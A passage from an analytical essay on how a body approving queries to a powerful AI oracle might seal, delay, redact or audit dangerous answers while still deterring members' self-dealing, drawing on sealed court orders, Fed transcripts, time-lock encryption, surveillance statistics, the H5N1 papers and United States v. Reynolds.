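The formula leaves out what the public loses when the body seals an answer, which can be a great deal. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize. A journal let them publish without the genetic sequence, because someone might use the sequence to make the toxin. Lewis and colleagues explain that this also severely limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins. Secrecy had kept the information from the people best placed to discover that the danger was exaggerated. A sealed oracle answer could be wrong in the same way, and only the approval body and a few recipients would be able to check it.

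Withholding can also lead to accidents. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mice published a finding that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated animals. Critics feared that someone might modify smallpox, a related virus, in a similar way. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realizing what it could do. Some experts also credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues still think disclosure needed a stronger justification than it did for the toxin, because the worst outcome was a threat to civilization.

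Publishing information and withholding it can both be dangerous. When two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between mammals, publishing the mutations risked helping someone build a dangerous strain, but keeping them secret would have left health agencies not knowing which mutations to look for in wild birds. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors" in such a case, and choosing the form of disclosure that gives defenders the largest advantage over all of them.

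Secrecy may fail by drawing attention to what is being hidden. Bostrom noted that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable and work harder on it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues similarly argue that when scientists attempt secrecy late, anyone following a public quarrel over whether to release a result learns which result to look for.

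Bostrom also warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that access to classified information is the chief source of power for many insiders. If the body seals the flaw in the payment software, its nine members know how to break into the system, and nobody else knows they have that knowledge. Telling the manufacturer would remove most of that advantage, but if the sealed answer is about how to sway voters, there may be no equivalent party to tell.

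The body can avoid choosing between publishing an answer and sealing it by refusing the question. Bostrom listed investing less in discovering certain kinds of information as one possible response, and Lewis and colleagues recommend judging hazards before the work begins. But if the body refuses, it also loses any cure or defence the answer might have contained, and it often can't tell how dangerous an answer is until it has read it.

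A seal is worthwhile only if H exceeds these losses combined, including any self-dealing the seal might hide. But the body itself estimates H, and if it doubles each of the three factors, H becomes eight times as large. Publishing the factors would help a little, though a damage figure in the trillions beside a virology laboratory's name would reveal that a dangerous answer exists. In the RAND procedure, outside experts may advise, but the organization's leadership makes the final decision, and the paper concedes that such self-regulation can fall short. If each seal had a time limit, outsiders would have to trust the body's estimate only until the seal expired.

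## Delayed disclosure

Under delayed disclosure, the approval body seals an entry now and publishes it in full later. If the body in the running example opened its 40 sealed entries after three years, the public would read the members' five private queries along with the 35 dangerous ones. This works if the 35 have become harmless by then and disclosure can still have consequences for the members. Whether both conditions hold depends on how the rules set the opening date and who may change it.

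### Clocks and triggering events

Under a fixed clock, an entry opens a set period after the body seals it. Anyone who knows the sealing date can work out the opening date, and the members have nothing left to decide. But no single period suits every danger. Two years is far too long for the flaw in the payment software, which the manufacturer could repair in three months, and far too short for the pathogen answer.

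The body can instead tie the opening to an event, such as the release of a repair or the licensing of a vaccine. This follows the hazard more closely, but somebody has to notice the event and declare that it has happened. A good trigger, such as the manufacturer releasing a repair, is visible to outsiders and can't be held back by the body. "When the danger has passed" is a poor trigger because the body's members would decide when it had been met. Some events never happen, so a trigger also needs a deadline, with the entry opening at the repair or after a year, whichever comes first.

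Software security already uses such an arrangement, called the disclosure window. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately, gives them time to fix it, and publishes the details when the window closes. Anthropic (2026) follows this practice for flaws that Claude finds in widely used open-source software, with time limits set by its Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure policy. Its public dashboard releases the information in stages. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainers, the dashboard shows only a date and a cryptographic fingerprint of the finding. After notifying them, Anthropic adds the discovery date, status and severity ratings. It names the project and the type of bug only when the window closes.

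The window works as a check partly because the maintainers, who are outsiders, learn early what the finder found and when, so they can complain if the details don't appear on time. But they can't complain about a flaw that nobody has reported to them. If the window started only when they were notified, an approval body that wanted to keep a flaw for its own use could delay notifying them. For an oracle, the window should therefore start when the answer arrives.

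Disclosure windows can cause problems even for an honest finder. Anthropic notes that maintainers are receiving more reports than before, and it decides when to contact them partly based on how many they already have. If an oracle found flaws faster than people could repair them, its operators would have to either publish details of unrepaired flaws or keep extending the windows.

### When the time runs out

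When the period ends, an entry can either open by default, unless someone acts to keep it closed, or stay closed until someone acts to open it. The two rules would give much the same result if officials were attentive. In the federal court in Houston, officials were busy, so the default determined almost every outcome.

The court's magistrate judges approved police requests to monitor phone and internet use. They sealed most of these orders "until further order of the court" so that suspects wouldn't learn of the investigation. Stephen Smith, one of the judges, had the court's staff count the orders issued from 1995 to 2007. *In Re Sealing & Non-Disclosure of Pen/Trap/2703(D) Orders* (Smith, 2008) reports that the judges had sealed 3,886 orders with that wording, and that the public could read nine of them by 2008. Smith wrote that the sealed envelopes were overflowing the clerk's vault.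 The other 3,877 orders stayed secret because the judges almost never had a reason to look at an old order again, not because anyone had decided to seal them for good.

The end of the investigation was the obvious time to lift these seals, but no rule made anyone responsible for doing so. In *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered* (2012), Smith pointed out that law-abiding people whose records the government had searched would never find out, because they would never face charges. Extrapolating from a few districts, he tentatively estimated that federal magistrate judges issued more than 30,000 secret surveillance orders in 2006. The US District Court for the District of Columbia had the same problem as Houston. Ruling on a journalist's request to open its surveillance files, it acknowledged that such records typically stay under seal indefinitely.

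Secrecy that takes no effort to maintain may also spread. In *Kudzu in the Courthouse* (2009), Smith reported that the annual share of Houston's search warrants issued under seal had nearly tripled since 2001. His 2008 opinion put the share at 13 to 25 percent in the years up to 2001 and 52 to 72 percent afterwards, and the docket contained no explanation.

If the approval body sealed 40 entries a year under the Houston rule and opened them at the Houston rate, about one of its first 400 would be open after ten years. Publishing entries by default when their seals expire would remove this problem, but the pathogen answer would then be published if a clerk forgot to renew its seal. A public calendar of expiry dates would help with both problems. Building on Smith's idea of a public cover sheet for sealed orders, Frankle and colleagues suggest that courts post each seal's expiry date so that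 outsiders know when to ask for the document. The calendar would also show the body's staff when a renewal was due.

### Who may extend a seal

Smith began to seal his own orders for 180 days and to grant extensions if the investigation was still going on or there was other good cause. He told the blog Grits for Breakfast (2013) that very few orders to track a phone's location, if any, needed secrecy beyond a year. That is one judge's recollection, but the government had to apply to him for extensions.

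Renewal for good cause doesn't always work well. Federal law requires the government to notify the target of a wiretap within 90 days after the surveillance ends, but a judge may postpone the notice for good cause. According to the leading treatise on surveillance law, which Smith cites, the 90-day maximum has become a minimum in practice, and judges routinely grant further postponements. Both rules require the government to give a reason, and the most likely explanation for the different results is how closely the judge examines it.

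A judge is separate from the police, but an approval body that extends its own seals would be judging its own requests, so the voting rule matters a great deal. If a simple majority of the nine members is enough, five members can hide their private queries forever. If an extension takes seven votes, any three members can block it. The rule could also become stricter with each renewal, with five votes for the first extension, seven for the second, and the consent of a court for any after that. Nobody who asked the question or received the answer should vote. With a high threshold, three careless members could force the release of very dangerous information, so a failed vote might send the entry to the court instead of straight to the public. If all nine members are dishonest, only the court's part of this procedure would help.

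Frequent renewal votes can wear out the people who cast them. Suppose ten of each year's sealed entries stay dangerous for decades and the body reviews each one every six months. After ten years it would have 100 such entries and need 200 votes a year to review them, and members would probably start approving renewals in batches. Less frequent reviews would give members time to examine each entry properly, but a wrongly sealed entry would stay hidden for longer.

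### What waiting does to deterrence

The earlier estimate of hazard was H = m × D × T, where T is the time until others would find the answer or defences would be ready. If the body waits d years before publishing, the hazard that remains is

H(d) = m × D × (T − d)

until d reaches T, and zero after that. Waiting also weakens the threat to a dishonest member, because the loss L on exposure shrinks over time. Suppose it halves every h years. The threat still deters a gain of g when

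pL × 2^(−d/h) > g, which means d < h × log₂(pL/g).

In the earlier example, where logs were published promptly, the gain was $1 million and the expected loss pL was $2,565,000. If the halving time h is two years, the longest delay that still deters the member is 2 × log₂(2.565), or about 2.7 years. The halving time is invented, like the other figures.

| Delay | Member's expected loss | Hazard left, software flaw | Hazard left, pathogen answer |
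|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,565,000 | $20 million | $100 billion |
| 3 months | $2,352,000 | $0 | $97.5 billion |
| 1 year | $1,814,000 | $0 | $90 billion |
| 5 years | $453,000 | $0 | $50 billion |
| 10 years | $80,000 | $0 | $0 |

Delayed publication can contain a dangerous answer and still deter abuse of power only if the delay is longer than T, the time the answer stays dangerous, and shorter than the limit on deterrence. For the software flaw, any delay between three months and 2.7 years meets both conditions. No delay meets both for the pathogen answer, because it stays dangerous for more than seven years after the threat of exposure has stopped working.

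Legislators can lengthen h by pausing the limitation period while an entry is under seal, or by making a former member forfeit their pension and repay the gains with interest. These measures don't help against a member who uses the oracle to win an election or take over a government.

The member can also exploit any system in which the delay depends on the kind of hazard. If virology queries were withheld for ten years and queries about software flaws for three months, a careful member would disguise the query as virology.

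### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

An accident at the US Federal Reserve provides some evidence about whether officials care about publicity that is still years away. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and its members believed that staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, they learned that typed transcripts of the recordings had survived in the archives. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended this policy to all future meetings. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

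*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) was the first study to use this episode as a natural experiment. Its dataset recorded disagreement voiced in the committee's discussions, which is more common than dissenting votes. Members became less willing to disagree with the chairman once they knew the transcripts would be published. In a VoxEU column, Meade and Stasavage added that off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions had been frequent before 1993 and that prepared statements became more common afterwards.

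Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the text of the transcripts. (Prat is the economist whose model of conformity appeared earlier.) They followed the 19 people who were on the committee at the time of the discovery, from four years before it to four years after. They treated two parts of each meeting separately: a review of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, and a debate on policy, in which they react to the chairman's proposal. The changes per member were:

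| Measure | Review of the economy | Debate on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +9.5% | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | −10% (not significant) | −15.7% |
| Questions asked | −2.5% (not significant) | −29.4% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% |

Members talked for longer, brought more data and asked each other fewer questions. Hansen and colleagues warn against attributing all of this to publicity. The economy changed over those eight years, and after 1993 the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which could have removed short interjections. They therefore also compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings. Publicity should affect newer members more because they have less established reputations.

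Disclosure had both good and bad effects on the newer members. In the review of the economy, they cited more figures and covered more topics, which suggests that they had prepared harder. In the policy debate, they spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and used less of the language of dissent. To see which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what other members discussed later. The newer members became more influential after 1993, particularly with Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

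The result is encouraging for delayed disclosure, because the prospect of publicity five years later changed what people did. It also means a delay doesn't remove the timidity Prat's model predicts. But these officials were trying to look competent, and nobody measured theft. Disclosure after a long delay also seems to influence mainly people with careers ahead of them, so it might barely affect a member of the approval body who plans to retire soon.

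Officials can also move the awkward part of a conversation off the record. Hansen and colleagues quote a former governor who recalled that the chairman used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. They found stronger effects when they looked only at the presidents of the regional banks, who work outside Washington, so such visits probably don't explain their results. Private visits would be easier in an approval body whose nine members might all work on one corridor.

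### Encryption that opens on a date

All the rules so far depend on somebody opening the entry when it is due. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) looked for a way to encrypt a message so that nobody, including the sender, could read it until a set time had passed. In their time-lock puzzle, finding the key to the message takes a known number of calculation steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't make it faster.

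The sender multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number a. The solver has to square a, divide by n and keep the remainder, then do the same to the result, t times in all. If a computer can do S squarings a second and the secret should last T seconds (here T is just the length of the lock), the sender sets t = T × S. The final remainder is

b = a^(2^t) mod n,

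and the sender publishes the key K in the disguised form K + b (mod n), along with a, n, t and the encrypted message. The sender doesn't have to do all that squaring, because anyone who knows p and q can first reduce the enormous exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For a small example, let p = 7, q = 11, a = 2 and t = 10. The solver starts with 2 and squares ten times modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16 directly. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, the solver can't find p and q in any reasonable time. The sender discards p and q after making the puzzle, and so loses the shortcut too.

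However, an approval body needs a delay of a set number of years, and the puzzle only sets an amount of computing. The wait begins when somebody starts working on the puzzle, and a faster machine shortens it. Rivest and colleagues thought the method best suited to periods of under a month. In 1999, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set a public puzzle that needed about 80 trillion squarings. According to *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* (MIT CSAIL, 2019), a programmer named Bernard Fabrot solved it after three years and three months of computation, 15 years earlier than MIT's scientists had expected. A team with specialized chips took two months. An approval body that had locked up a pathogen answer this way would have badly misjudged how long it would stay safe.

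Rivest and colleagues also proposed a version that controls the release time more precisely. Independent agents each publish a new secret at regular intervals, such as every hour. The sender splits the key into shares and encrypts each share with a secret that one agent will publish at the chosen hour. If any five of nine shares can rebuild the key, the message can be opened on time as long as five agents are still working, and it can't be opened early unless five cheat.

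*tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) puts a similar idea into practice using the League of Entropy, a network of organizations that jointly publishes random values. At each interval, enough members must jointly sign the current round's number. The signature also decrypts everything encrypted for that round, and people can encrypt to a future round without contacting the network. drand (2023), the project behind the network's software, announced in March 2023 that its main network supported the method. *tlock* lists embargoed legal documents and vulnerability reports among the method's possible uses.

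If the Houston judges had locked their orders this way, nobody would have needed to remember them. Once the approval body had published the encrypted copy of an entry, it couldn't hold that entry back. Outsiders would no longer have to trust the approval body with the key, but they would have to trust that too few of the network's members would conspire to unlock the entry early, and that enough of them would still be operating in ten years to unlock it.

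The time lock can't be cancelled once the encrypted file is published, because copies will be on computers that the body can't reach. If the vaccine is late, the pathogen answer will still become readable on schedule. The body could add a second layer of encryption and give that key to a court, but disclosure would then depend on the court, which could forget or refuse to release the key. Time-lock encryption therefore suits entries that will almost certainly be harmless by a known date, such as one describing a flaw in software that the manufacturer will have withdrawn by then.

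It also doesn't prove that the right document is inside. Rivest and colleagues point out that observers can't tell whether the locked message is junk until the opening date. A dishonest member could lock up a blank page and retire before anyone found out.

### Answers that stay dangerous, and answers that others can soon get

A cheap way to start a pandemic that nobody can defend against might be as dangerous in fifty years as it is today. Any fixed opening date would be reckless, and renewing the seal every few years would in effect make it permanent, so delay provides no check in such cases. The body can at least keep these cases few by publishing a short list of subjects that qualify for a seal without an end date. The list would include pathogens but not ways to persuade legislators. A dishonest member would still be tempted to file a private query under pathogens.

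Sometimes secrecy ends earlier than the body planned because other people get the same answer from their own AI systems. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. If these models lag behind the oracle, T for many answers can't be much longer than that lag, whatever the body assumed about human researchers. If the lag is one year, T for the pathogen answer falls from ten years to one, the hazard of immediate publication falls from $100 billion to $10 billion, and a one-year delay is well within the 2.7 years for which exposure still deters.

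That inference is risky. A lag measured on general tests averages over many tasks, so an open model might be able to answer this question long before or long after it matches the oracle's overall score. Somebody also has to think of asking, and the unskilled attackers Lewis and colleagues worried about often won't. A short lag is therefore a weak reason to publish a recipe for a pathogen, but a much better reason to give the answer to vaccine makers the day it arrives, because they may have only a year before others can get the same answer.

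## Redacted logs and published totals

Delaying publication doesn't help if an answer will still be dangerous in fifty years. The approval body could instead publish that log entry immediately with the dangerous parts removed. This works less well if the parts that would help an attacker are also the parts that would expose a dishonest member.

### Four ways to cut an entry

Suppose the national grid regulator asks the oracle on 4 March which three substations would black out the north of the country if they failed on the same evening. Two of the regulator's engineers receive the answer on 6 March. At one member's request, Northline, a transformer seller owned by that member's brother, receives it too. The body could publish this log entry in four ways, listed from most to least revealing.

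| What the body publishes | What readers see | Self-dealing still visible | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything but the answer | Grid regulator asks which three substations would black out the north if they failed together. Approved 7 to 2. Sent to two engineers and Northline, 6 March. | Improper questions, unequal refusals, favoured recipients | The idea of attacking three substations at once |
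| A category instead of the question | Grid regulator, electricity supply. Approved 7 to 2. Sent to two engineers and Northline, 6 March. | Favoured recipients, some unequal refusals | That an answer about the grid exists |
| Asker and date only | Grid regulator, 4 March. | Heavy use by one asker, suspicious timing | The likely subject |
| Yearly totals only | 1,000 queries approved, 40 sealed. | A sudden rise in sealing | Very little, from one year's total |

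Removing only the answer works best when the question is obvious. Anyone could guess that virologists want to know which mutations help a virus spread, so publishing that question gives little away. In the grid example, the question itself would give an attacker a hint.

Replacing a query's wording with a category removes the hint but keeps Northline's name, so a journalist can still look up the company's owner and find a story. However, readers can't see any abuse that shows only in the wording. For example, if the body's secretariat asks which arguments would sway each legislator and the body files the query under "public communication", the entry looks like ordinary office work.

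Publishing only the asker's name and the date seems a poor compromise. It removes Northline from the entry but still reveals the subject, because readers can guess that a grid regulator asked about grids.

The earlier deterrence estimate assumed that readers would recognize self-dealing in 60 percent of the entries they could read in full. Suppose they recognize it in only 20 percent of entries that show a category instead of the question. Then p is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.171, and a member who stands to lose $5 million has an expected loss of $855,000. That is six times the expected loss for a sealed entry, but still less than the $1 million gain. A $6 million penalty would deter the member, whereas a sealed entry would require a penalty of more than $35 million.

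### Judge Smith's cover sheet

Stephen Smith, the magistrate judge who counted Houston's forgotten seals, proposed a redacted entry of this kind for American courts. In *Reforming ECPA's Secret Docket* (2012), he suggested that a one-page public form should accompany every application for a surveillance order. Civil courts had used a similar form since 1974. A prosecutor would sign the sheet and fill in:

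- the agency applying
- the law it relies on
- the kind of search or monitoring it wants
- the type of crime, if specified
- the company that will receive the order, if specified
- whether it wants the order sealed, and for how long
- whether it wants to delay telling the target, and for how long
- the case numbers of any earlier or related requests

The sheet leaves out the target's name and the facts of the investigation. Smith thought courts could almost always release this much, even when they had to seal everything else. He also wanted each sealing order to justify the seal with findings, explain why redaction wouldn't be enough, and include a time limit or another way to lift the seal.

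Outsiders could use the sheets to learn when to ask for a sealed order. As Frankle and colleagues note, the public could also use them to compile statistics on surveillance. Researchers could find out, for instance, which agencies ask for the longest seals.

For an oracle, the most useful field may be the one for related requests. A member who splits an improper question into ten innocent-looking ones would have to either link them, which exposes the pattern, or leave the field blank, which is a statement that somebody might later prove was false. But members fill in the sheet that is supposed to check them, and someone like Tara Lenich, the Brooklyn prosecutor who forged wiretap orders, would probably not have done so honestly.

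A body might also argue that redaction takes too much staff time. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument during a journalist's long campaign to open surveillance files. According to the Reporters Committee's *Federal court issues win for public access*, Judge Garland compared the argument to closing high-profile trials because of the cost of crowd control.

### What outsiders learn from totals

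Some secretive bodies publish only totals. One is the board of American officials that runs the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which faces a choice much like that of an oracle's keepers. When an American agency discovers a software flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about, the board decides whether to report it or keep it for hacking. The charter, the U.S. Government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

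The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, has to report on the process. Its *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* fits on one page. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new and 10 were reconsidered from earlier years. ODNI doesn't know how many of the 39 the manufacturers fixed, because the agencies don't collect that information.

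Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that outsiders could work out that officials had previously voted to keep those ten flaws secret, but not for how long. They also couldn't test the government's claim that it discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviews, because ODNI didn't publish how many were kept secret. The 39 disclosures would be 91 percent of the total if the board kept 4 flaws, but only 9 percent if it kept 400. Flaws that agencies buy under a non-disclosure agreement skip the review. The law called for public figures going back to 2018, but ODNI had released only those for 2023 when Zero Day reported on it.

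American surveillance statistics are much fuller. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and the FBI can search some of that material for messages to or from Americans. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives 349,823 foreign targets for 2025, up from 291,824. The FBI made 7,413 searches about Americans in the latest reporting year, up from 5,518. ODNI calls the increase slight, though it is about a third. Searches have still fallen steeply since 2021, when there were 2,964,643, according to The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year*.

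ODNI also explains how it counts queries. If agents search for the same email address fifty times, it counts one query. If they run fifty different terms in a single batch and only one concerns an American, it counts fifty. Removing duplicates reduced the FBI's 2022 figure from around 200,000 to 119,383.

Even with the rules published, readers could not see searches that officials hadn't classed as queries. *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, a Just Security article by critics at the Brennan Center, describes a filter that let FBI agents open a foreign target's messages and pick out those involving a particular American. The FBI didn't treat use of the filter as a query, so it neither counted nor audited these searches. Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter in August 2024, and the FBI switched it off in early 2025. The critics conclude that nobody knows the true totals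 for 2024 and 2025.

A staff report from the government's privacy oversight board is more favourable. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), the staff found that the FBI hadn't originally seen filtering as a separate query and now records it as several. They interpreted the fall in searches as a sign that the 2024 reforms were deterring unnecessary ones. Both accounts could be right, since the fall from nearly three million is too large to dismiss without evidence of filtering on a huge scale. But the number of searches missing from the published totals is unknown, so the totals can't show how much of the recent decline is real.

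In March 2026, the court that supervises this surveillance objected to such filters in a secret ruling. Eight days later, an official fact sheet put the FBI's compliance rate at 98.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The government missed a 13 September deadline to release the ruling or a summary of it. PPC Land's *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* reports that the dispute has gone to court. An approval body could shrink its totals in the same way by not counting follow-up questions as queries.

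The third and oldest example is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which the US patent office can forbid an inventor to publish an invention that defence agencies consider dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists, which collects the patent office's figures, put the number of secrecy orders in force at about 6,000 in the early 2020s. The office issues roughly a hundred new orders a year, and each expires after a year unless an agency renews it. Outsiders can therefore infer that agencies have renewed most of the orders many times, but they can't tell whether the agencies had good reason to.

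A list of categories revealed more than the totals because engineers could dispute the specific criteria on their merits. The Federation obtained a 1971 list of subjects that agencies wanted to review for secrecy, and it included solar cells more than 20 percent efficient.

Itemized lists also let outsiders notice what is missing. VulnCheck, a security company, went through Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws and couldn't find the one flaw Anthropic had named when it announced the project. There may be an innocent explanation, but nobody would have known to ask for one if Anthropic had published only a total.

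### The bird flu papers

In 2011, the two laboratories that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals tried to publish their work. The attempt to redact their papers shows how hard it can be to remove a dangerous answer from a published paper while still giving it to the people who need it. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*. Both laboratories had worked with ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people.

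That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked both journals to publish the conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Vaccine researchers and health agencies with a legitimate need would receive the omitted parts privately.

Nobody had a system for holding the details, deciding which of the world's flu laboratories qualified to receive them, and making sure that none of those laboratories passed them on. The law made this harder. American freedom-of-information rules might have forced the government to release whatever it held, and export controls that exempt openly published research can still apply to results that scientists share in private. The information was already spreading, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September.

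In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought together flu experts, who concluded that it was better to publish both papers in full after a delay than to publish redacted versions quickly. The American board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts. Fouchier's made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died, although early accounts had led many people to assume they had. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared by the end of June.

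The reversal can be read as good judgement, since the board changed its mind when it got better information, but Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to favour publication. Either way, the board had recommended a redaction before anyone had worked out who would get the full text. Tiered access to biological data, in which approved researchers see more than the public does, is a later attempt to solve that problem. An approval body would need a list of approved recipients for each kind of hazard before it asked its first question.

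### How readers undo a redaction

A redaction can also fail because readers can combine what remains with other information. Suppose the log shows only that the grid regulator asked about "electricity supply" on 4 March. Two weeks later, the regulator advertises for security guards at three named substations. Each document is harmless alone, but together they reveal the oracle's answer. A careful redactor would have to account for everything else a reader could find, including documents that don't exist yet.

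Published totals can reveal withheld figures. If the body reports 40 sealed entries, of which 22 concern software, 12 chemistry and 5 persuasion, and leaves out only the figure for virology, readers can subtract to find that it is 1. Comparing totals from different years can also reveal withheld details. When the National Security Agency (NSA) reports on foreign communications, it usually hides Americans' identities, and other agencies can ask it to reveal them. ODNI reports that the NSA revealed 12,873 identities on request in 2024 and 24,487 in 2025, and attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers' attempts on critical infrastructure. If everything else stayed about the same, that one report accounted for some 11,600 identities. ODNI presumably considered this safe to disclose, but an approval body that published weekly totals could easily reveal more than it intended.

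Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a way to limit this kind of leak by adding random noise to the published figures. Take any two logs, A and B, that differ by one entry, and let M be the random procedure that turns a log into a published figure. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible figures,

Pr[M(A) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(B) is in S].

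When ε is small, the published figure is almost as likely with the entry as without it, so readers learn little about whether the entry exists.

Suppose a rival laboratory knows that the body sealed either 6 or 7 virology queries, depending on whether one particular query took place. The body adds a random whole number to the true count before publishing it. This number is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving at each step. The body therefore publishes 7 with probability 1/3 if the true count is 7 and 1/6 if it is 6. No published total is more than twice as likely under one count as under the other, so e^ε = 2 and ε is about 0.69. A rival who thought the two counts equally likely before seeing a published total of 7 would now give a probability of 2/3 that the query took place.

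The noise changes the count by only 1.3 on average, which matters little for a total of 40 but a lot for a category with one entry. Repeated publication also weakens the protection. If the body publishes the same count ten times with fresh noise each time, the odds can shift by a factor of up to 2^10, or 1,024. The body therefore has to limit the total ε across all its releases.

Publishing totals designed to conceal individual entries has a drawback as a check on power, because it hides a member's query for private ends as well as it hides a legitimate one. The totals can show the public that the sealing of entries has doubled, but a single entry may be the only evidence of an abuse. Separate bodies can compute joint totals without pooling their records, but these are no better at exposing a single dishonest query.

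### Who decides what is hazardous

All these methods leave the most important decision to the approval body, which chooses what to cut and which category to put in its place. The best-known American case about such a decision began in October 1948, when a B-29 bomber crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine men died, including three civilian engineers whose widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, saying that releasing the report would endanger national security and reveal secret military equipment.

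The trial judge asked to read the report in private to check this claim. The government refused again, and the judge ruled for the widows. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three without reading the report. It held that a court should not insist on seeing a document, even alone in chambers, when there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. The widows settled for less than the trial court had awarded them.

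The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the dead engineers found it online in 2000. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to install heat shields that its own orders required. It contained no technical description of the secret equipment. The families concluded that the Air Force had lied to hide its negligence.

They went back to court, but a federal appeals court disagreed with them in 2005. It held that the Air Force's claim could reasonably have covered the workings of the B-29 and its mission as well as the equipment on board. In 1950, a Soviet analyst might have learned something from details that look trivial now. Redaction is difficult for the same reason, because harmless details can be revealing when combined. This argument is reasonable, but it can be used to justify sealing almost anything.

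The harsher reading seems more natural to anyone who compares the claim with the report, but it is hard to prove what officials believed fifty years earlier. Whether or not they were honest, the seal hid evidence of negligence from the people entitled to sue over it. The Air Force could have removed any sensitive details about the flight and handed over the pages about the heat shields. Nobody outside the government could insist on this without having read those pages.

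### Reasons, reviewers and originals

A law could require a body that redacts its query logs to give a reason for every redaction. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI systems, does this for the safety documents that large developers must publish. A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

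A stated reason for a redaction helps only if somebody can show when it is false. "Public safety" fits almost any entry, but someone with the original could check in minutes whether it "contains a method for making a livestock virus spread between people." The Air Force gave reasons too, and they sounded convincing for half a century. SB 53's exception for reasons that would themselves be dangerous to disclose is sensible, but a dishonest body would use it often.

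A second reviewer can catch a false reason for a redaction before it takes effect, if the reviewer may read the whole entry and doesn't depend on the body for the job. The trial judge in *Reynolds* was independent but could not read the report. The American biosecurity board had read the flu papers, but Osterholm's complaint suggests that a reviewer can also depend too much on whoever sets the agenda and picks the briefings. A reviewer for an oracle should be able to call its own experts, and should approve each entry's category as well as its redactions, so that the body can't log a question about swaying legislators as "public communication".

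Keeping the originals makes a later check possible. A five-year retention period may suit a company's safety documents, but it is too short for a log that might seal a pathogen answer for ten years, because the body could lawfully destroy the original after five. The retention period should start when the seal ends. SB 53 doesn't appoint anyone to read the unredacted originals routinely. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the act, but even if discovery were certain, that penalty would only equal the gain in the running example. A dishonest redactor has little to fear from a retained original unless an outsider has the right to read it while the redactor is still in office.

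## Auditors cleared to read everything

A cleared auditor is an outsider who may read sealed entries in full but must keep them secret and tell the public only whether the approval body followed its rules. In *Reynolds*, such an auditor could have checked for the trial judge whether the Air Force's claim about its accident report was true. In the running example, auditors could read all 40 sealed entries and announce that 35 were rightly sealed and 5 were not, without revealing anything that would help a would-be poisoner.

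But the auditors can't show anyone their evidence, so a citizen who distrusted the nine members would have to trust the auditors instead. That is an improvement only if the auditors have less reason to lie, which depends mostly on the terms of their job.

### What an auditor needs

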